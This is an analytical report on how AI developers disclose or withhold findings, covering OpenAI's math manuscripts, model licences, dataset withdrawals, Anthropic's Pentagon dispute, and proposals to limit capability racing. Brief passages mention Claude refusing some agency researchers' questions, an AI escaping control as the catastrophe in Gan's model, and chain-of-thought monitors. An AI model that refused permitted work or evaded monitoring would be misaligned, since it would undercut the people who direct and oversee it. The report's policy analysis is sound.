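Outsiders began finding errors at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof and adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. OpenAI had warned that some proofs without Lean code might contain mistakes. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos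 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to have errors, possibly serious ones.

These corrections are evidence that publishing the outputs worked, but they also show how much work it leaves to readers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Few people can check an incomprehensible proof, even when it is public.

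A computer can confirm that Lean code proves something, but somebody still has to confirm that it proves what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

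Outsiders can also check whether a result is new without access to the model. Scientific American reports that mathematicians traced the key step in a result from OpenAI's Astra to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result creative.

Claims about the model itself are much harder to test. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat the claim of one prompt to one agent as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The success rate is also uncertain. Dividing 372 groups of results by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a group isn't necessarily one problem, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant. The questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself. If so, its success rate is weaker evidence of how it would do on questions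 that people had already tried and failed to answer. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model did not solve.

Releasing the manuscripts gave competitors less than releasing the model would have, but it showed them which problems an AI system could solve. A developer with its own capable model could try the same problems, study the ten summaries of reasoning, or use the proofs as training data.

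### Whether readers should trust the hidden part

Critics of partial disclosure object that it lets a company make an impressive claim while withholding evidence that might weaken it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) said the launch of Mythos came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, complained that Anthropic's 244-page technical document on the model had no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. These were fair questions at launch. The dashboard has since supplied much of the missing information, and Anthropic did not have to describe any unpatched flaws to publish these totals.

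Security is a weaker excuse for secrecy in mathematics. OpenAI has not shown that publishing its prompts would help anyone do harm, although it may have commercial reasons to hide them. AGMAI asked laboratories not to use mathematical results to market their models. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee suggests that the October release may have been partly an attempt to distract from the dispute over Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on that problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Records of the prompts and the material available to the model might settle this kind of dispute, which is about how OpenAI obtained a proof rather than whether the proof is correct.

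Publishers can reply that vetted reviewers can check what the public can't see. This is a good answer when the reviewers can reproduce the result and are free to say it is wrong. Anthropic's security firms reproduce the flaws, and their published disagreement with Claude's severity ratings suggests they aren't simply approving its claims. But Anthropic hires them and publishes the figures, so their independence is limited.

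AGMAI is more independent, but its role is different. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that OpenAI does not pay the members or restrict what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The members advised OpenAI on how to release the manuscripts and did not endorse the results. A publisher can easily blur the difference between advice and endorsement. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times reported that it had not endorsed them. Readers who hear that independent experts were involved need to know what those experts examined.

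In late October, OpenAI tried giving experts more responsibility. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three approaches. OpenAI published the mathematics and left others to explain it. It also published a claimed disproof of an important hypothesis in computer science, and asked a group that includes the people who proposed the hypothesis to examine and explain the disproof. For a result in physics, OpenAI let an outside group decide when to release it. The groups will get academic credit for what they write, but OpenAI won't seek any for its models' discoveries.

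The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI claims to have proved that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is related to another of the Millennium Prize problems. Five physicists are withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. This could spare other researchers from studying a false proof, but five people may also miss an error that a larger group would catch. Meanwhile, the public can't evaluate the claim. A hash of the proof, posted on the day of the announcement, would at least let outsiders check later whether the physicists had released the original or a repaired version.

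## Licences, patents and withdrawal after publication

Once a finding is public, its publisher can't stop people from obtaining it, but may still be able to forbid some uses. A licence sets terms for using a model, dataset or program, while a patent gives its owner rights over a method. A publisher can also withdraw a release and hope that people stop using it. A company that offers hosted access has a simpler option, which is to close a customer's account. The table shows how much control each of these gives.

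| Means of control | What it covers | Who has to notice a breach | Whom the publisher can act against | Secret users | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Code, data and perhaps weights | The publisher | People who agreed to it, or anyone who copies the work if copyright applies | No | Only if a court there will enforce it |
| Patent | A method, whoever builds it | The patent's owner | Anyone who uses the method where the patent applies | No | Only in countries that granted it |
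| Withdrawal | The publisher's own copy | Nobody | Nobody, unless a licence also applies | No | No |
| Terms of hosted access | Use of the host's servers | The host, from its own records | Any customer | Partly, since the host sees requests but not purposes | Yes, if the host can identify them |

### Licences that restrict use

Ordinary open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, add a list of forbidden uses. BigCode, an open research collaboration, chose one for a model that writes computer code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone can use the model free of charge, but people who share it or a modified version must put the same or similar restrictions in their own legal agreements, so that, on paper, later users are bound too.

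*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences of this kind and found that nearly all prohibit a use outright. Such bans are easy to write but can rule out harmless uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, mention licences that forbid using a model to provide medical advice. That rule would bar a careful clinic as well as somebody selling fake cures.

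These licences have spread quickly. In September 2022, only 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, the most common family, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAILs on 12.1% of models there, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. But several prominent model families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, have no restrictions on use, so someone whose project would breach a RAIL can often use one of those models without breaking any licence.

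Meta wrote its own terms for its Llama models. They prohibit uses including military applications, espionage and weapons development. They also protect Meta's business by requiring a separate licence for services with more than 700 million users. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's output to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 but required developers who build on the model to put "Llama" at the start of their model's name.

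A researcher can't attach terms like these to an idea in a paper. Copyright protects the paper's wording and any code that comes with it, but US law explicitly excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. A reader who learns the method and writes a new program hasn't copied anything the author owns. Proposals to attach ethical conditions to ideas therefore have to rely on researchers' customs.

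### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence gets much of its force from copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is illegal, and a licence gives permission on certain conditions. If a user breaks a condition, the copyright owner may be able to sue for infringement. But if nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think US copyright probably doesn't protect weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights are also functional, since they determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and copyright doesn't cover purely functional things.

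One counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

A developer could claim rights in other parts of the system, but these claims have problems too. Most training data belongs to someone else, and taking everything available on the internet involves little creative selection. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but users can switch to other software. A developer could also argue that the weights contain copies of text it owns. AI companies are unlikely to try this, because authors who sue them make much the same argument.

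A licence may still work as a contract, but only between the people who agreed to it. Somebody who clicks "I agree" on Meta's download page has probably made a contract with Meta, but somebody who downloads the same weights from another person's page that shows no terms probably hasn't. Even a valid contract can fail in court, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would in effect create a copyright. A 1996 appeals court decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, made it unlikely that contract claims would be overridden, but Henderson and Lemley see courts in other parts of the country moving away from that decision.

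All of this is uncertain because developers have hardly tested it. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. Developers had obvious opportunities to sue, since people had used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued website operators over such images, but under state law and without help from the developers.

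Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. They point out that companies also use their terms against competitors and critics. The image company Midjourney once threatened in its terms to "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money, while researchers were testing whether its model could produce infringing images. It removed the wording after they complained.

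California's AI Transparency Act makes developers put a hidden label in AI-generated content, and their licences must require licensees to keep the labelling function. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but revoking the licence doesn't delete the licensee's copy of the model.

### How restrictions get lost

Even if courts enforced these licences, many people who reuse a model would never see the original terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under more permissive terms.

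Similar changes happen when people build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and arranged their licences in an order that 84% of the licence changes between a model and its descendants follow. Seven of the first eight licences in this order are commercial or otherwise restrictive, including those for Llama and Google's Gemma, and models tend to move from these to more permissive ones. The order shows the usual direction of change, but not what share of all derived models lose their restrictions.

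Even if most people keep the licence restrictions when they pass a model on, the losses accumulate. If a third dropped them each time, only about 30% of copies would still have them after three steps.

The effect of licence terms on later users depends on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, a later user still needs the owner's permission, even if somebody earlier removed the terms. If the licence is only a contract, that user never agreed to it. The developer could sue whoever removed the terms, but would have to find that person first.

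Hosting sites can enforce a licence without going to court, and much faster than a court could. Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Hugging Face staff explained a takedown by citing the underlying project's licence and saying the rights holder had requested the removal. However, the licence may have been a convenient reason to remove something politically awkward.

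### Llama and China's military

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military questions and called the result ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. They designed ChatBIT to process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions, and hoped to use later versions for strategic planning and command.

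Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. But Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms on a public model. It could not remotely disable ChatBIT, and suing a foreign army's research institutes would probably require the help of a Chinese court.

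It is unclear which licence terms applied, because the reports don't establish which version of Llama was used. Reuters calls the model Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 under a new licence, but gives its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B.

ChatBIT may not have been very useful. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". She had an interest in playing down the model, but Reuters couldn't confirm its abilities, and the paper didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

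The breach became known because the researchers published a paper about it. Pomfret and Pang found others the same way. Two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company with military ties had used Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama for police intelligence. If a military laboratory had kept its work secret, they could not have found it this way.

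Meta had already found it hard to control copies of Llama inside the US. In March 2023 it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting the first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

### Patents

A patent can cover a method, which copyright can't. The owner can sue people who use the method without having agreed to any terms, including someone who invented it independently. In return, the owner has to publish a description that would let a skilled person carry out the invention. Anyone willing to ignore the patent can follow that description.

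Google applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, the month before its researchers published the design, and received a US patent in October 2019. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek built their language models on transformers anyway, and Google doesn't appear to have tried to stop them.

The patent's owner might have struggled to enforce it if it had tried. The patent's main claim describes a network with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. GPT-3 and most later chat models use only a decoder, so their developers could argue that the claim doesn't cover these models. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, a patent owner may also find it hard to prove what design the model uses.

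A better example of using patents to prevent harm comes from biology. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR. When it licensed them to the agricultural company Monsanto in 2016, it barred Monsanto from using CRISPR to make gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population, or seeds that grow into sterile plants. These conditions had a good chance of working because Monsanto sold its products openly and the Broad knew whom to sue.

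Patents would do little against a secret user. A patent also costs money to obtain and maintain, usually expires 20 years after filing, and applies only in the countries that grant it. A researcher could use one to stop a shop from using a vision method in its cameras. But in the US, a patent owner can't stop the government, or a contractor working for it, from using an invention, even in a missile. If they use it without permission, the owner can only claim compensation.

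### Withdrawn face datasets

A publisher who regrets a release can take it down. In April 2019, the creators of two large datasets did so after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images and how others were using them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC contained videos of people on Duke University's campus.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied whether researchers stopped using two datasets after they were withdrawn. They started with 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and chose the two most cited of those withdrawn. They then collected papers that cited either dataset or something made from it, and checked about a fifth of these papers to see which had used the data.

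| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers checked | 276 | 275 |
| Papers that used the data or a derivative | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, after withdrawal | 54 | 73 |
| Copies of the original still online | On two sites | None found |
| Derived datasets with original images still online | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories of models trained on it still online | 20 | None found |

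Scaling up from the sample gives an estimated total of about 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they couldn't find every derivative. Some of the 2020 papers probably describe work that began before the withdrawal, so not all of these researchers may have ignored it. But a project already under way could often continue, because the data was still easy to get.

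Most later use was of derivatives, which the creators could not delete. They also didn't clearly tell people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the apology didn't appear on the dataset's official channels. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by Peng and colleagues about the project, reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences. A clear request to stop using the data might have given those conferences a reason to refuse such papers.

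Licences did little to control how the datasets were used. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but of 21 repositories offering models trained on it, three kept that condition and 18 used licences that allow commercial use. When Microsoft took down the dataset's website, it also removed the licence, so later users couldn't check the terms there. DukeMTMC's licence also banned commercial use, but it did not bar police forces or armies from using the dataset.

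Withdrawing a dataset makes it harder to examine. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found serious problems in a large collection of images and captions, argues against retracting such datasets. It says that closing them after an audit is often "a step backwards", because the underlying problems remain and researchers lose access. This argument is strongest when companies have already trained products on the data, since outsiders may need the data to understand how those products behave.

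### Enforcing terms on a hosted service

A company that hosts its model can enforce its terms by suspending a user, without proving that it owns the weights or finding a court with authority over that user. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group that supported his campaign. The developer could still look for another model, but OpenAI had a far quicker remedy than any Meta had against ChatBIT.

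The host still has to notice the breach, which means monitoring business or personal conversations that may be confidential. Henderson and Lemley were unsure how much monitoring hosts did in 2024. They also cite tests in which models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice, although the providers' terms restricted such use. Powerful customers can fight back against enforcement, and a customer who loses an account can return under another name, as Anthropic said Moonshot did on a large scale.

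### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes.

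After talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that he relied on two laws. The decision barred Claude from the department's contracts and from other contractors' work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

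Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company more widely for refusing its demands.

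On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have had "noble intentions" but held that this law didn't require a bad motive. In the majority's view, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

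The court's majority treated Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms as part of the risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Under that reasoning, a developer could give up its power to switch a model off and still be treated as a risk because it had trained restrictions into the model.

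Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It argued that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers to cover any government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

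The restrictions seem to have kept Claude out of some military work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost, quotes a CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "those things that they refuse to do". He said Anthropic's terms also banned battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader list than the two uses at the centre of the negotiations. The same page cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed. That use would not necessarily have breached either of Anthropic's two conditions.

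Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed this. A smaller company might have given in. Anthropic can refuse to supply a model for autonomous weapons, but it can't stop the department from buying one elsewhere.

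## Secrecy, competition and shared limits among laboratories

The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because other companies sell comparable models. Customers are more likely to accept a developer's conditions when they have no good alternative, so the developer's control over downstream use depends partly on its lead over other developers, which publishing a finding can shorten.

A lead also gives a laboratory time to test safeguards. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend four months on testing before it releases a model. It can finish the tests and still release first. If publishing its method has cut the lead to two months, rivals could release first while it is still testing. The laboratory must then choose between shortening the tests and losing its lead.

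The leader can also influence how others use the technology. It decides who gets early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and businesses that build products on the first capable model have to accept the leader's rules. But nothing makes a leader spend its time on safeguards, and it may use the six months to train a stronger model instead.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. His answer for the near future differs from the one for the period when advanced AI arrives.

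In the short term, openness lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, since one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Bostrom expected this benefit to be small because so much was already public.

In the longer term, openness may also lead companies to do less research, because a company that can't keep its ideas to itself earns less from them. But researchers who can read one another's work waste less effort repeating it, and companies would still have some reasons to invest. They need their own researchers to understand other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, so the originator may have the market to itself for a while. Openness also helps companies recruit talented young researchers, who want to publish work that shows what they can do.

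Bostrom thought a single developer's decision to be more open would plausibly speed up AI, at least in basic research, but he could not say whether a general rule requiring openness would speed it up or slow it down. He thought faster progress would probably be good in the short and medium term. For example, self-driving vehicles could eventually prevent most road deaths, then estimated at 1.2 million a year. He expected broad economic gains to outweigh the harm to some workers.

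His main concern was the race to build advanced AI. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors. A laboratory would then be more likely to lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down or limited its model's performance. The laboratory with a two-month lead and four months of tests to run faces this risk.

Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals, and thought it plausibly good in both the short and the long term. He also wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. In the long term, he thought, openness in general may make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Whether openness is good overall may depend on whose welfare counts, since someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept more risk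 for earlier benefits than someone who gives future generations equal weight.

### What happens if every laboratory publishes at once

Bostrom's concern about racing applies when openness narrows the leads between laboratories but still lets one of them win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine a more extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. In the model, the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

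The model covers three laboratories during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them, such as losing control of an AI, destroys what all three stand to gain. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with better protection.

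The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.

The three laboratories race because of what each gains and loses by taking one more month. V is the reduction in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, if all three take the extra month.

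- If one laboratory delays alone, the hazard falls by only V/3, because the other two carry on. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because it has to wait longer, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be about 8.3%.
- If a common rule makes all three delay, the hazard falls by the full V and nobody's chance of winning changes. The delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%.
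- If everyone publishes at once, the three share one frontier, and each laboratory's research moves it for all of them. When one slows down by the same amount as before, the frontier moves back by only a third of a month. The hazard falls by V/3, but the cost of waiting is also only a third of 0.25%, and nobody falls behind. The delay is again worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%.

The table shows what follows with Gan's numbers.

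| | V needed to accept another month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, with a prize for speed | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or immediate publication by all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The model assumes that laboratories' total computing power doubles every six months, so AI still advances when they use only 0.06% of it for capability research.

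Gan took the inputs of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the table is not evidence of how dangerous a race would be. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25%, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. The argument about publication depends on delay making development safer, not on those figures. If a laboratory learned nothing about safety while it waited, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

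Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of this ideal. A laboratory that publishes late keeps its head start until it publishes. A laboratory that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, can also read what domestic laboratories publish. Gan adds that publishing only to domestic laboratories would require limiting foreign access. That limit would be difficult to maintain, since the finding would have to reach every domestic competitor at once without leaking abroad.

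The model also leaves out criminals and others who would deliberately misuse a finding, because the catastrophe it describes is an AI escaping control. Laboratories that applied its conclusions would slow their race by giving up nearly all control over how others use their findings.

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom worried that companies might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from their ideas, and in Gan's model that loss of profit makes laboratories slow down. They would disagree more about partial openness, but Gan's formula for the prize gives some support to Bostrom's concern about it. With two laboratories and the same value for a head start, gaining a month raises a laboratory's chance of winning by 0.9 percentage points if it is already two years ahead, and by 1.9 points if the two are level. Publication that brings rivals level, but still lets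 one pull ahead, could therefore make each month gained more valuable.

### What laboratories do in practice

Leading laboratories delay or withhold some of their research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and tightened its review of papers. Current and former staff criticised the changes. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new policy, and another said that being unable to publish could ruin a career. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

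An embargo preserves a laboratory's lead while still letting outsiders check the finding eventually. But Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only four months, so a rival may match a finding before a six-month embargo ends. In Gan's formula, a six-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 1.6, which would restore much of the incentive to race.

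More than half of the 317 AI unicorns (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) studied in a 2026 preprint had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. Together, the 317 companies accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. These figures come from Celina Zhao's news report on the preprint, quoted on the blog Roughly Daily.

The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, where several laboratories now announce their main results. OpenAI's announcement of o1, for example, would not have qualified. Some of the companies may also have little to publish because they sell products built on other developers' models. The study is therefore better evidence that these companies stay out of the scientific literature than that they are hiding important findings.

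### OpenAI's perplexity scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay disclosed a previously private measure of how well the company's models predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

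A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers take the natural logarithm of each of those probabilities, drop the minus sign, and average the results over the text. A lower average means better predictions.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The three logarithms, without their minus signs, are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

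OpenAI tested its models on a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table lists the essay's scores and converts each into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
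| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The change from 37% to 47% looks small compared with the change in what the models can do. Pachocki argues that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one with a score of about 0.76 began to produce major results. He thinks a similar jump could occur as soon as 2027 in research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Progress on safety would probably not keep up.

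Pachocki acknowledged that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more than this disadvantage.

### A common limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Before crossing it, they might have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set a new limit and a new condition for crossing it. He also wants common methods for testing advanced models and for challenging each developer's argument that its model is safe.

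Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. The proposal therefore does not yet require anyone to stop anything.

A limit on research would not reduce risk much unless laboratories adopted it together. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories cuts its research to the coordinated level, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and risk falls by 27% as much as it would under a common rule. A shared promise would not hold by itself, since each laboratory could improve its odds by secretly speeding up. The others would need a way to detect this, and a common measure of progress might provide one.

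If laboratories agreed to limit computing power instead, the limit would miss the gains developers keep making from the same amount of computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

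The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, asks them to adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and to meet regularly to set safety standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that perplexity could be part of those discussions. The accord does not limit speed, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

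### Problems with the measure

A limit would need scores that are comparable across laboratories, and at present they aren't. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 80 for two models, so both predict the whole passage equally well. If the first model divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 125, they score 0.80 and 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model's developer but not the first's.

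This problem seems fixable. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. The two models would then get the same score.

Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's code is a reasonable test for models that write a lot of code, but Pachocki admits that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned from different material. Most outsiders can't run the test, because the code is private. If laboratories published a common test, a developer could train on it and raise its score without improving the model. A developer close to a limit would also have a reason to choose training data that made its model score worse on the test but left it just as capable elsewhere.

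Even OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable. According to Mowshowitz, the company may not have corrected for the change in how its models divide text that came with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the test used little data.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then improve a model through post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1. This can make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so perplexity alone would have captured almost none of the progress between them. A laboratory that reached the limit could keep improving its models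 through post-training, and the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to detect much of that progress.

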